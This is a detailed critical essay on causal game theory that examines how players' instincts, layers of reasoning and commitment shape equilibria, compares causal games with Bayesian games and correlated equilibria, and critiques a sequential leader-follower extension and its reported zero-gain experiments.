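| **Player 1 opposes instinct** | −0.5, −2.5 | −2, −2 |

A player who takes a fixed action acts against instinct half of the time, so when both do this, each gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Always opposing instinct gains a player another 0.5 and lowers the other's payoff, whatever the other does. Each player therefore picks L3, the only set that permits this, and both end up with −2. The layer choice is pure and the dominance theorem holds, yet two classical players, who cannot consult their instincts, would get −1 each. If both kept only L1, they would get 0, but either could then gain by taking back L3. The choice of layers is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, so making it in advance does not help the players escape.

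### More than one equilibrium

In the second example, forgetting L3 helps player 1 only if the players reach the right equilibrium. The layer table contains another pure equilibrium, in which player 1 picks L3 and player 2 picks L2. Player 1 gets −1 there and would get −2 by switching to L1 or −1.5 by switching to either of the other sets. Player 2 also gets −1 and would get −2 by switching to L1 or still −1 by switching to L1 and L2 together. Neither player can gain by switching, so Find-CNE may return this equilibrium, in which case being able to forget L3 does not help player 1.

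One could set this equilibrium aside because it relies on a weakly dominated choice. Player 2 never does worse by picking L1 and L2 than by picking L2 alone, and does better unless player 1 picks L3. Game theorists often discard such equilibria, but the definition of a causal Nash equilibrium does not exclude them, and the dominance theorem also holds at this one.

Mixed layer choices cause a different difficulty. Suppose that player 1 picks L3, while player 2 picks L2 with probability 0.8 and L1 and L2 together with probability 0.2. Player 2 gets −1 from either set. Player 1 gets −1 as well, and by switching to L2 would get

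0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 0 = −1.2,

so this is an equilibrium of the layer selection game. Step 3 now combines player 2's two sets, which gives player 2 both L1 and L2 for certain. That changes player 1's incentives. Against a player 2 who always has L1 available, player 1 would get 0 by picking L2, but the procedure has already assigned L3 to player 1, who gets −1.

The strategies from step 4 satisfy the definition of a causal Nash equilibrium, although player 1 would gain by changing layers. Maiti and Bareinboim write in *Sequential Causal Games* that no agent in a causal Nash equilibrium can gain by switching to an excluded layer. This single-step game shows that the statement can fail when the layer choice is mixed. Their theorem on the subject does require the choice to be pure.

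One could avoid the problem by treating the interaction as an ordinary two-stage game. The players would draw their sets according to their mixed strategies, see which sets were drawn, and then play the resulting restricted game. The payoffs they compared when choosing layers would then be the payoffs they received.

A restricted game may also have several equilibria, in which case the analyst has to choose which one's payoffs to enter in the layer table. In the earlier example of the couple who want to spend the evening together, going to the ballet is worth 2 to the first partner and 1 to the second, and football the reverse. If their instincts are coin flips unrelated to the payoffs, L1 is useless. When both use L2, ballet for both and football for both are equilibria, and they remain so if the ballet lover may also use L1. An analyst could enter the ballet payoffs in the cell where the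 ballet lover has only L2, and the football payoffs in the cell where the ballet lover also has L1. The ballet lover would then appear to gain 1 by losing access to L1, even though L1 is useless.

Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that a causal game can have several layer selection games and several causal Nash equilibria, but they give no rule for choosing among them. In their second example, each restricted game has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs, so each cell can be filled in only one way, and the choice between equilibria arises only in step 2.

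### Forgetting as a commitment

Player 1 benefits from giving up L3 only if player 2 knows about it. If player 1 gives it up in secret, player 2 still expects player 1 to act against instinct and takes a fixed action. Player 1 then also takes a fixed action and gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from keeping and using L3.

Player 2 also has to believe that player 1 will stick to its announcement. Suppose player 1 announces that it rules out L3, and player 2 responds by following instinct. If player 1 keeps to the announcement, both get 0. If player 1 breaks it and opposes instinct, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −2. A sensible player 2 would therefore hesitate to rely on the announcement.

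Maiti and colleagues deal with this partly by assuming it is common knowledge that each player can forget some actions and choose layers. They also suggest that players can restrict their reasoning by limiting their capabilities. Acting on instinct requires no special equipment. A player who wants to mix interventional actions may need a source of randomness, such as a coin. Counterfactual actions require introspection, so a player who refuses to observe the instinct cannot use L3.

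The common-knowledge assumption is too weak for the argument, because player 2 may know that player 1 can forget L3 without knowing whether player 1 has done so. Others cannot easily check a refusal to look inward, and player 1 can reverse it any time before acting. A limit on capability is more convincing if it is visible and hard to undo. For example, player 1 could write "0" on a piece of paper before any instinct has formed and, in front of player 2, hand it to an agent with orders to carry it out.

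That would be an ordinary commitment, like the one a Stackelberg leader makes. Having more options can also hurt a player in ordinary games. If we read the payoff table of the second example as a classical game with three actions for player 1, deleting the bottom row helps player 1 in the same way. The causal model explains what the actions are and divides them into layers that a player might plausibly give up as a group.

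Ordinary commitment is also more flexible than a choice of layers. Suppose that player 1 can visibly commit to any strategy, and commits to opposing instinct 79% of the time and following it 21% of the time. Player 2 then gets

- −2 × 0.79 + 2 × 0.21 = −1.16 by following instinct;
- −1 × 0.79 − 2 × 0.21 = −1.21 by taking a fixed action.

Player 2 follows instinct, and player 1 gets 2 × 0.79 − 2 × 0.21 = 1.16. This is much better than the 0 that player 1 gets by giving up L3, and player 1 takes an L3 action most of the time to achieve it. The comparison favours player 1, who commits first here, whereas both players choose at once in the layer selection game. Player 2 would also have to trust player 1 to keep to the percentages. Still, a player who can commit this strongly should not use that power to give up L3.

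For comparison with an ordinary game, Maiti and colleagues let each player in the classical Prisoner's Dilemma decide beforehand whether to keep only cooperation, only defection or both. If both keep only cooperation, each gets −1. But a player who expects the other to keep only cooperation can keep defection and use it, getting −0.5 and leaving the other with −7. In every equilibrium of this prior game, both players defect and get −1.9 each. Forgetting an action therefore does not help in the classical game, even though both players can see and trust the restriction.

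### Learning an opponent's unseen instincts

Find-CNE needs the payoffs for every combination of rules. Learning them from experience is hard because players can see what an opponent does but not what the opponent felt inclined to do. Maiti and colleagues propose a two-player algorithm, Ctf-Nash-Learning, that infers these inclinations from the outcomes.

During a learning phase, both players note their instincts and then act at random, as in the counterfactual randomisation of the casino example. In each round, player 1 records their own instinct, both players' actions, and both payoffs. The algorithm then groups the rounds in which player 1's instinct and both actions were the same. Outcomes within a group can still vary with player 2's instinct, so they form a mixture with one component for each instinct player 2 might have had.

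Maiti and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated rounds of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, with instincts that are always wrong. Two of the groups in which player 1 defected despite an instinct to cooperate show how the method works.

| Player 2's action | Outcome in about 9,000 rounds | Outcome in about 6,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0, −14 | 0, 0 |
| Defects | 0, 0 | 0, −8 |

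Each group splits 60 to 40, so the algorithm matches the components across groups by their frequencies. It labels player 2's instinct A in the 60% component and B in the 40% component. When player 2 has instinct A, cooperating gives player 2 a payoff of −14 and defecting gives 0. When player 2 has instinct B, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives −8. Without the frequencies, player 1 could not tell which outcome in the first row belongs with which outcome in the second.

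The algorithm can now calculate what happens when player 1 uses a rule f and player 2 uses a rule g. The average payoffs are

Σ P(x′) pᵢ Rᵢ(x′, f(x′), g(i)),

where the sum runs over player 1's instincts x′ and player 2's labels i. P(x′) is the frequency of player 1's instinct, pᵢ is the frequency of label i given that instinct, and Rᵢ is the average outcome for that combination of instincts and actions. For example, let player 1 always defect, and let player 2 cooperate on A and defect on B. If player 1's instinct is to cooperate, which happens 60% of the time, player 2 averages 0.6 × (−14) + 0.4 × (−8) = −11.6. If player 1's instinct is to defect, the corresponding figure is −4.8. Player 2's overall average is therefore

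0.6 × (−11.6) + 0.4 × (−4.8) = −8.88.

This is player 2's exact payoff when player 2 follows instinct and player 1 defects. Maiti and colleagues obtained −8.848 from the simulated data, and every other payoff in their learned table is within 0.05 of its exact value.

Player 1 still doesn't know what A and B stand for. A might be an instinct to cooperate or to defect, so "cooperate on A, defect on B" might mean following instinct or opposing it. This doesn't matter if player 2 may use every rule, because swapping the labels only changes the order of the columns in the payoff table, and player 1's equilibrium strategy stays the same. It also doesn't matter if player 2 may use only fixed actions, which don't depend on the labels. But if player 2 may follow instinct but may not oppose it, player 1 has to know which column is which. The algorithm therefore leaves out L1, and L1 and L2 together,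 as choices for player 2. The theorem guarantees a correct result for player 1 only if player 2's equilibrium choice of layers is L2 or L3.

The guarantee depends on two further conditions:

- It must be possible to recover the components of each mixture from the data. This works if outcomes are deterministic and differ between instincts, as in the test, or if they follow Gaussian distributions. If player 2's instinct makes no difference in some group, the algorithm treats the group as a single component and borrows the frequencies from another group.
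- Player 2's instincts must occur with different frequencies for each instinct of player 1, since otherwise the algorithm cannot match the components.

The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma meets these conditions, but the example in which more options hurt does not. The instincts in that example are equally frequent, so they give the algorithm nothing to match. Player 2 also has L1 and L2 in the equilibria that pay 0. Removing the player 2 choices that the algorithm omits leaves only the L2 column of the layer table, where player 1's best choice is L3, which pays −1. The learning method therefore does not help in the case that motivated the layer selection game.

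Both players must also be willing to act at random while they learn, and player 1 must be able to see player 2's payoffs. In the two groups above, player 1 always gets 0, so player 1 could not use its own payoffs to learn about player 2's instinct. Maiti and Bareinboim later developed the same idea of recovering unseen instincts from mixtures for games with many moves.

In Maiti and colleagues' Q-learning simulation of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, players gained layers on a schedule set by the experimenters and could not choose to give one up. Maiti and colleagues therefore did not test whether players would learn to choose layers.

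They also calculated equilibrium payoffs for prisoners who misread their circumstances with a probability between 0 and 1, and concluded that having L3 is better than having only L2. With the payoffs used here and independent errors, that is true except when each prisoner reads the circumstances correctly between about 27% and 73% of the time. In that range, defecting is better than every other rule, whatever the other prisoner does, so both defect and get −1.92 each, whether or not they have L3.

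## How the model compares with Bayesian games, correlated equilibrium and structural causal games

A game theorist might doubt that instincts require a new kind of game, because Bayesian games, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, already describe players who act on private information. A prisoner in the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma is such a player, since they know their own instinct but cannot see the other prisoner's. If an instinct is simply a type, the term for a player's private information in a Bayesian game, then a counterfactual action is an ordinary strategy.

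### Instinct as a type

One can translate a causal game into a Bayesian game term by term:

| Causal normal form game | Bayesian game |
|---|---|
| Instinct | Type |
| Probabilities of the instincts, which follow from the hidden causes | Common prior |
| Average payoff for given instincts and actions | Payoff function |
| Rule from instinct to action | Strategy |
| Counterfactual-policy equilibrium | Bayes-Nash equilibrium |

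A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', given the common prior.

Take the prisoners of M2, whose instincts are always wrong. An instinct to cooperate means that a prisoner's circumstances are bad, which has probability 0.6, and an instinct to defect means that they are good. Suppose that player 2 acts against type. Player 2 then defects in bad circumstances and cooperates in good ones. If player 1 is inclined to cooperate, cooperating yields

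0.6 × (−14) + 0.4 × (−1) = −8.8

on average, and defecting yields 0. If player 1 is inclined to defect, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields

0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−3) = −6.

Player 1 therefore does best by acting against type in both cases, and by symmetry so does player 2. Both get 0, as in the causal analysis. The payoffs of the other strategies match too. For example, if player 1 always defects, they get −6 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so their expected payoff is −2.40, as found earlier.

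Any causal normal form game in which every player may use L3 (counterfactual) actions is equivalent to a Bayesian game in which each player's type is their instinct. A strategy in a Bayesian game is a function from types to actions, and a counterfactual action is a function from instincts to actions. The two games have the same strategies and the same average payoffs, so they have the same equilibria. Maiti and Bareinboim use this equivalence in their May 2026 learning algorithm, which solves a Bayesian game at each state with the natural action as the type. In 2025, Maiti and colleagues had written that an instinct, once noted, becomes "a new type of information".

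Not every Bayesian game can be translated into a causal normal form game. An instinct is one of the player's own actions, so a prisoner with two actions has at most two types. In a Bayesian game, the same prisoner could have three types if he can tell good, middling and bad circumstances apart. To cover such cases, Maiti and colleagues add variables that players observe before they act.

They nevertheless treat Bayesian games as limited to L2 actions, and argue that instincts can do better. In their example, a police officer faces an armed suspect, who is a criminal with probability 0.1. Criminals shoot and civilians do not. If the suspect is a criminal, the officer gets 0 for shooting and −2 for holding fire. If the suspect is a civilian, the officer gets −1 for shooting and 0 for holding fire. An officer with no further information should never shoot, which yields −0.2 on average. (With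 the payoffs that Maiti and colleagues print for the suspect, a criminal facing such an officer would do better not to shoot, so this is not strictly an equilibrium. The comparison below doesn't depend on that.)

A well-trained officer's instinct is right 90% of the time, and following it yields

0.1 × 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.11.

An untrained officer's instinct is wrong 90% of the time, and following it yields −0.99. Maiti and colleagues point out that a law against shooting would therefore be harmful if officers are well trained and beneficial if they are not, even though the Bayesian game is the same in both cases.

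But it is the same only because the officer's type leaves out his instinct. If the type includes it, the trained officer follows his instinct, the untrained officer does the opposite, and each gets −0.11. The untrained officer has to know that his instinct is usually wrong, but an L3 player in the causal model has to know this too.

### What the causal model adds

Maiti and colleagues expect the objection that one can rewrite their model as an ordinary game. They answer that the causal model is needed to derive the payoffs, show which actions a player can carry out, order the actions into layers, and link instincts with actions.

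Deriving the payoffs is harder than it looks. An onlooker who watches the prisoners of M2 act on impulse would record these averages:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1.4, −1.4 | −8, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −8 | 0, 0 |

Anyone who mistook these figures for the payoffs of a game would advise both prisoners always to defect and expect them to go unpunished, but each would get −1.92. The causal model explains the error, since prisoners who defect on impulse in M2 always have good circumstances, while those who defect on advice often do not. An experimenter can also estimate the payoffs correctly without knowing any of the equations, by recording instincts and assigning actions at random. Once the payoffs are known, the causal game and the Bayesian game have the same equilibria, but they differ in what the analyst has to specify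 or measure beforehand.

Which actions a player can carry out is also a matter of how the game is specified. To oppose an instinct, a player has to stop, notice it and override it, and some players may be unable to do this. A Bayesian game assumes that players know their types and can respond to them. If an analyst knows that a player cannot introspect, they can delete every strategy that depends on that player's type. The causal model gives a reason for deleting these strategies, but the smaller game has the same solutions whether it is described in Bayesian or causal terms.

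Ordering the actions into layers can change the prediction because it lets players choose layers in advance, as in the example where player 1 benefits from forgetting L3. But a Bayesian game could include a similar stage, in which players publicly decide whether to look at their types. Hammond and colleagues note that extra information never has negative value for a single decision-maker but can in a game, if the other players know about it. L3 harms player 1 in this way. The prediction therefore changes because players can commit, which doesn't require a causal model.

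The most distinctive addition is the link between instinct and action. The names of the types in a Bayesian game are arbitrary, so M1 and M2, which differ only by an exchange of these names, are equivalent as Bayesian games. But when both prisoners act without thinking, the result is good in M1 and bad in M2.

A standard Bayesian game cannot be used to predict what unthinking players will do, because it does not specify how a player would act without deliberating. Adding a default action for each type would amount to adding the causal model's equation for the instinct. That equation also makes it possible to learn from impulsive behaviour, since people who follow their instincts reveal them through their actions.

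### Instincts as shared signals

In a correlated equilibrium, players also act on signals, such as the coin a couple tosses to choose between the ballet and football. The coin does not affect how much they enjoy the evening. Instincts can serve as such signals if hidden causes influence the instincts but not the payoffs. Suppose the weather, without the couple noticing, inclines both to ballet on half of all evenings and both to football on the other half. If they follow their instincts, each gets 1.5 on average, as with the coin. Neither can gain by deviating, because an evening apart is worth nothing to either.

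A correlated equilibrium can be described as a plan that privately recommends an action to each player, where no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. An instinct is also a recommendation. So if hidden causes do not affect the payoffs, following their instincts is an equilibrium for all players exactly when the joint distribution of those instincts is a correlated equilibrium of the payoff table. An instinct that carries no information about the payoffs can therefore still be useful if it carries information about what the other player will do. Maiti and Bareinboim exclude this possibility from their 2026 model by assuming that the players' instincts are independent in any given state.

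If hidden causes affect the payoffs as well, instincts can achieve more than a coin. Maiti and colleagues give an example in which the couple's payoffs depend on whether the ballet or the football is a major event. The four cases are equally likely, and an evening apart is again worth nothing:

| Major event | Both go to the ballet | Both go to football |
|---|---|---|
| Ballet only | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
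| Football only | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Both | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Neither | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The averages of the two columns are 2, 1 and 1, 2, which is the couple's original payoff table. When only one event is major, both partners are inclined to go to it. Otherwise, each partner's instinct is an independent coin flip. Following instinct then yields

(3 + 3 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 1.875

for each. (The labels in the original are inconsistent. Taken literally, they send the couple to the wrong event and yield only 0.375 each. The table above uses the labels that produce the figure of 1.875 that Maiti and colleagues report.)

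It is an equilibrium for both partners to follow instinct. If the first partner is inclined to go to the ballet, going there yields 2.125 on average and going to football yields 0.125. If the first partner is inclined to go to football, football yields 1.625 and the ballet 0.625. The second partner's payoffs mirror these. No coin toss could do as well, because the couple's combined payoff in the original table is never more than 3, and following instinct gives them 3.75.

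The causal model therefore leads to a different prediction from correlated equilibrium in the classical table. It leads to the same prediction as a Bayesian game in which the partners' types are correlated, because such a game can represent what a partner can infer from their instincts about both the evening and the other partner.

Maiti and colleagues also define a causal correlated equilibrium, in which an outside signal tells each player which natural, interventional or counterfactual action to take. They treat information and layers as two independent dimensions of a game. This is a reasonable way to organise the models if "information" means only outside signals, but an L3 player's instinct is also information.

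### The dispute over structural causal games

In an appendix, Maiti and colleagues argue that the structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues lack the full causal hierarchy, leave out hidden common causes, cannot represent natural actions, and handle counterfactuals badly. Maiti and colleagues are mostly right about the published definitions but underestimate what one can build with them.

Maiti and colleagues argue that structural causal games reduce the hierarchy to a single level because they treat every decision as an intervention. That is true of the players' options, which include no natural action. But under Hammond and colleagues' definition, fixing the players' decision rules turns a structural causal game into an ordinary structural causal model, so an analyst can still ask questions at all three levels. Hammond and colleagues work through an example of each in their hiring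 game.

It is also true that the definition rules out hidden common causes. Hammond and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. But a cause can be hidden from a player without being hidden from the diagram, like the worker's temperament in the hiring game. One can draw the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, with

- a variable for each prisoner's circumstances, with arrows to both payoffs;
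- a variable for each prisoner's instinct, with an arrow from that prisoner's circumstances;
- a decision for each prisoner, with an arrow from that prisoner's instinct and arrows to both payoffs.

This diagram satisfies the assumption of independent hidden causes. Each decision rule now maps instinct to action, so the diagram represents the same Bayesian game as before. M1 and M2 have different equations for the instinct, so they are different structural causal games. Maiti and colleagues say the two worlds correspond to a single structural causal game, but that is correct only if one leaves the instincts out.

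The drawback of this approach is that the analyst has to name the common cause and include it in the diagram. Maiti and colleagues use causal diagrams in which a dashed two-headed arrow can show that two variables share a hidden cause without specifying what it is. This is an advantage for an analyst who suspects a common cause but can't identify it.

Maiti and colleagues consider replacing the natural action with a default action, but reject the idea for two reasons. A player who knows nothing about the hidden causes has no grounds for choosing one default equation over another, and a player who could use the hidden causes as inputs would be observing them. Neither objection applies to a separate variable for the instinct, because the analyst chooses its equation, just as Maiti and colleagues chose X′ = R ⊕ U, and the prisoner sees only the result.

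Structural causal games can also represent a prisoner who acts on impulse. Hammond and colleagues let the analyst specify which decision rules are acceptable for each player, even a rule that minimises the player's own payoff. For an impulsive prisoner, the only acceptable rule would be to copy the instinct. Maiti and colleagues object that such additions would turn structural causal games into causal normal form games. That seems right for games with a single simultaneous move, but it means that the two models differ only in convenience for those games.

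The example of the loyal prisoners, which Maiti and colleagues use to support this criticism, contains an error. The prisoners' instincts share no hidden cause with anything else. Maiti and colleagues write that if the prisoners are equally likely to be inclined to cooperate or defect, opposing instinct would raise the payoff from −2.5 to −1.46. But prisoners who opposed their instincts would still be equally likely to cooperate or defect, so the payoff would not change.

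Maiti and colleagues object that analysts usually cannot calculate counterfactuals with the procedure of Hammond and colleagues. Its first step uses observations to update the probabilities of the hidden variables, and in practice analysts do not know these probabilities. They accept that the procedure gives counterfactuals a clear meaning, which is what Hammond and colleagues set out to do. Maiti and colleagues also assume known probabilities in their own calculations for the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma.

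However, the objection reflects a useful distinction between what to expect from overriding an instinct and how a past case would have turned out after a different action. L3 actions depend only on the first, which an experimenter can measure, as in the casino.

### Bounded rationality or better information?

Maiti and colleagues present their model as an account of both rational and irrational behaviour, but only the player who acts on instinct has limited rationality in Simon's sense. An L2 player optimises as in classical theory, and an L3 player knows more and optimises just as thoroughly. Choosing layers is even more demanding. In a two-player game where each player chooses among four sets of actions, they have to compare the equilibria of 16 restricted games.

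The causal model takes the equation that describes an L1 player's limits as given. In M2, a prisoner acting on impulse cooperates 60% of the time, and would still do so if all the payoffs were five times as large, because the payoffs do not appear in the equation for the instinct. For a quantal response player, by contrast, multiplying the payoffs by five would have the same effect as raising λ from 0.2 to 1, which nearly eliminates cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. An analyst using the causal model could write a different equation for the higher stakes, but would first need to know how the prisoners' instincts respond to them.

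Maiti and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model does not restrict the form irrationality can take. The disadvantage is that the model can fit any pattern of impulsive behaviour, given a suitable equation and hidden causes. Haile and colleagues found the same problem with quantal response when the random shocks are unrestricted.

The causal model makes one prediction that an experiment could refute. Suppose an experimenter interrupts people before they act and assigns their actions at random. Those assigned the action they were inclined to take should do as well, on average, as people who take the same action without interruption. In the casino, both groups should win 15% of the time. A difference would suggest that the interruption had changed people's instincts or otherwise affected the results.

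Unlike the costly-computation model of Halpern and Pass, the causal model treats introspection as free. It is easy to see what a charge would do. Suppose that opposing instinct costs a prisoner in M2 an amount c, while the other three options cost nothing. Always defecting is better than cooperating or following instinct, whatever the other prisoner does, so only two options matter:

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 opposes instinct |
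|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | −1.92, −1.92 | −2.40, −c |
| **Player 1 opposes instinct** | −c, −2.40 | −c, −c |

If c is below 1.92, both prisoners introspect. If it is above 2.40, both defect, as in the classical game. Between these values, either outcome is an equilibrium, and introspection can leave both prisoners worse off. At c = 2, they get −2 each if both introspect and −1.92 each if both defect, but if only one stops introspecting, that prisoner gets −2.40. The prisoners of M1 avoid this problem because they get 0 by following their instincts, without introspecting.

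## November 2025: leaders and followers, and a negative result

In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners choose at the same time, so neither can learn from the other's choice. If one moves first, the second sees an action that may come from an instinct, and that instinct may reflect circumstances that matter to both.

In *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, Thumm (2025) extended the causal model to games with leaders and followers. He compared the outcomes with ordinary Stackelberg play and found no improvement in any test. He concluded that extensions of game theory based on rational choice are "fundamentally incompatible with causal reasoning advantages". The tests do not support such a general conclusion, and a very small game is a counterexample.

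Thumm revised the paper in January 2026, the same month it appeared at a workshop on AI agents. The workshop's organisers write in their announcement, FAST's *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* (2026), that game theory usually makes strong assumptions about rationality, and that agents built on language models may not fit them. Thumm offers the negative result as a reason to develop a different theory for such agents.

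### The leader-follower model

Thumm starts from a structural causal model and divides the players into leaders, who act first, and followers. As in the one-shot game, players have instincts and rewards, and may use natural (L1), interventional (L2) or counterfactual (L3) actions. The model comes in three versions, which differ in what a follower sees:

- with perfect information, the leader's action;
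- with mechanism information, the leader's action and the layer that produced it;
- with imperfect information, only a noisy signal of the leader's action.

The new element is mechanism information. Suppose an investor sees a colleague sell shares in a company. The sale is more informative if the colleague acted on a hunch than if a rule required a sale on that date. An investor with mechanism information knows which of these led to the sale.

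In a sequential causal Nash equilibrium (S-CNE), the leader chooses a layer and an action within it. The follower then chooses a layer and an action that are optimal in response, and neither player can gain by changing their layer or action. Unlike Maiti and colleagues' layer selection game, this setup has no earlier stage in which both players give up some of their layers.

Thumm finds the equilibrium by backward induction. For every layer ℓ and action x of the leader, the follower picks the strategy σ_F that maximises

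E[Y_F | ℓ, x, σ_F],

which is the follower's expected reward given that layer and action. The leader then picks the layer and the strategy σ_L that maximise

E[Y_L | ℓ, σ_L, σ_F*],

where σ_F* stands for the follower's replies from the first step.

These formulas suit mechanism information, since the follower's expected reward depends on ℓ. In the other two cases the follower does not see ℓ and has to estimate how likely each layer is, but the formulas do not include this estimate. Even with mechanism information, a follower who sees a defection and knows that the leader used L3 cannot tell whether the leader followed an instinct to defect or opposed an instinct to cooperate.

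Because a game may have several equilibria, Thumm proposes two refinements. The first, trembling-hand perfection, keeps only equilibria that survive small mistakes. It makes players take every action with at least a small probability ε, then lets ε shrink to zero. In the deterrence game, this excludes equilibria in which the adversary plans to attack whatever the defender does. That plan doesn't lower the adversary's payoff if the defender always bluffs, but if the defender sometimes commits by mistake, attacking yields −1,000 instead of −1. When the follower sees the leader's move, the refinement adds little because backward induction already excludes such empty threats.

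The second refinement, forward induction, applies when the leader makes an unexpected move. The follower must then assume that the leader is of a type for whom the move would be best against some reply. In the hiring game, suppose that a degree cost a lazy worker 6. A job is worth only 5, so a lazy worker would lose by getting a degree, whatever the firm did. A firm that unexpectedly saw a graduate would have to conclude that the graduate was hard-working. Thumm does not report using either refinement in the experiments.

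### Layer choice as a signal

A degree in the hiring game can be a signal because it is easier for hard workers to earn than for lazy ones. Thumm argues that a leader's choice of layer can also be a signal if the follower has mechanism information. The leader's type is then the true causal model, including how good the leader's instincts are. In a separating equilibrium, leaders with good instincts might use L1 and leaders with bad ones L3, so the follower could tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types choose the same layer, and the follower learns nothing about the leader's type from the choice.

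In ordinary signalling games, the sender chooses the signal deliberately. Thumm points out that a leader who acts on instinct may reveal information unintentionally, while a leader who uses L3 can exploit a known bias. He states the link to signalling as a proposition but does not prove it. The link also requires an addition to his framework, which contains only one causal model. A follower can be unsure which model is true only if the analyst adds others and says how likely each one is.

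Thumm's example is a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma in which the leader's instinct is to cooperate 70% of the time in one world and 30% in another. He writes that leaders in the first world can credibly signal that they are using L1, and that followers will respond by cooperating.

This cannot work if the payoffs depend only on the two actions, because defection then dominates and the follower defects whatever the signal. With the payoffs from the start, a leader who cooperates 70% of the time gets

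0.7 × (−7) + 0.3 × (−1.9) = −5.47

on average, compared with −1.9 from always defecting. The leader would therefore not use L1. Thumm's experiments also produced no separating equilibrium, although they included a Prisoner's Dilemma with instincts to cooperate.

### A hundred games and 240 contracts

Thumm first generated 50 games at random, giving each player between two and five actions. The games also varied in their causal structure, the follower's information, the distribution of payoffs and the quality of the instincts, which ranged from 0.2 (poor) to 0.8 (good). Four sizes of action set, ten causal structures, five information settings and three payoff distributions make 600 combinations, not counting instinct quality, so 50 games can cover only a small part of them.

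He then built five types of game in which he thought causal reasoning might help, and ran each with ten random seeds:

| Game | How causal reasoning might help |
|---|---|
| Coordination with several equilibria | Instincts pick the equilibrium that is best for both |
| The couple choosing between ballet and football | Mechanism information helps them meet |
| Stag hunt | Instincts overcome a lack of trust |
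| Anti-coordination | Instincts give the players different roles |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Instincts to cooperate overcome defection |

In all 100 games, social welfare (the sum of the players' payoffs) was exactly the same in the S-CNE as in the Stackelberg equilibrium, regardless of what the follower could see.

Most of the hand-built games are a less demanding test than they seem, because they leave little room for improvement once one player moves first. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters might get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If they choose at the same time, mistrust can lead both to hunt hares. But if the follower sees the leader go after the stag, the follower will join in, since that yields 2 instead of 1. Ordinary Stackelberg play therefore already gives both hunters the highest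 payoff in the game.

The same is true of the couple, because the follower goes where the leader has gone. With the usual payoffs, a visible first move also lets the players coordinate in the other coordination games. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves an obvious gain, but the follower still defects in that game if the payoffs depend only on the actions.

Leaders also chose L1 in 96% of cases, and according to Thumm, L1 led to the same actions as L2 would have. The 96% figure is hard to reconcile with his claim that leaders avoid L1 when instinct quality is below 0.5, since the random games included qualities as low as 0.2. Even if every hand-built game had an L1 leader, at least 46 of the 50 random games must have had one too.

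Good instincts raise a problem too. Thumm does not define instinct quality, but a natural reading of 0.8 is that the instinct picks the best action 80% of the time. A leader who followed it would then take a worse action 20% of the time and would usually do better with L2. Perhaps the program used only the most likely instinct, so that L1 and L2 gave equal payoffs, and recorded L1 when they tied. The paper does not give enough detail to check this.

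Thumm also simulated a government agency that designs contracts and the contractors who bid for them. There were 120 contracts with honest contractors and 120 with opportunistic ones. The S-CNE and the classical approach gave identical results, with no cost savings or reduction in variance. Both led to the same dominant strategy, an incentive scheme with truthful bidding. Every contractor already complied under the classical approach, so causal reasoning could not have raised compliance.

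### Thumm's explanation

Thumm attributes the zero gain to backward induction. He argues that a follower who sees an action chooses the best reply to it, regardless of which layer produced the action, so a leader gains nothing by choosing one layer over another. Leaders with good instincts take the same action under L1 as under L2, and leaders with poor instincts use L2, so both reach the classical outcome.

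He then looked for a gain among satisficing followers, who accept any reply within ε of the best. In his example, each player chooses 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, each gets 15. If both choose 1, each gets 10, and if both choose 2, each gets 5. They get nothing if their choices differ. Thumm supposes that rational players might have no way to pick among the three equilibria and would end up in each a third of the time. Average welfare would then be

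(30 + 20 + 10) / 3 = 20,

whereas players with a strong instinct for 0 would get a total of 30.

The figure of 20 favors the rational players because it assumes that their choices always match. If each picked an action independently at random, they would match only a third of the time, and average welfare would be about 6.7.

When Thumm implemented the example, the gain disappeared because Stackelberg play already yields 30. A rational leader chooses 0 because it offers the highest payoff. Any reply other than 0 then lowers the follower's payoff by 15, so even a satisficing follower chooses 0 unless ε is at least 15.

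Thumm infers that satisficing is not enough and that the leader must also be unable to identify the best equilibrium, a requirement he finds close to contradictory. A different example avoids this difficulty because neither player is confused about which outcome is better. Suppose the leader has only one action, and the follower can choose between a reply that gives the leader 0 and the follower 10, and a reply that gives the leader 20 and the follower 9. A follower who insists on the best reply picks the first, for a total of 10. A follower who accepts anything within 1 of the best, and whose instinct favours the second, picks that one, for a total of 29.

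Thumm also considers the objection that his argument is circular, since he defines the S-CNE in terms of rational best responses and then finds that those responses remove the advantage. He replies that this is the point, because any equilibrium concept based on mutual best response has the same limitation. In his view, a useful concept would need players who persistently fail to best-respond.

The one-shot game that Thumm set out to extend is already a counterexample to this reply. In M2, the prisoners gain by acting against their instincts, and each one's choice is a best response to the other's, because a best response can use the information an instinct carries about the payoffs. Thumm's formula for the follower includes the leader's layer ℓ, and whether ℓ affects the best response depends on how the rewards are generated.

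### When zero gain is certain

A player acting alone gains nothing from instinct if no hidden cause affects both the instinct and the reward. The same is true in a leader-follower game if the two players' instincts are independent of each other and the rewards don't depend on the hidden causes of either instinct, or on anything correlated with those causes.

Let r_L(x, y) and r_F(x, y) be the average rewards of the leader and the follower when the leader is set to x and the follower to y. These are the entries in the classical payoff table. Suppose the leader has the instinct X′ and uses any rule h, so that the action is h(X′). The leader then takes action x with probability

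p(x) = P(h(X′) = x).

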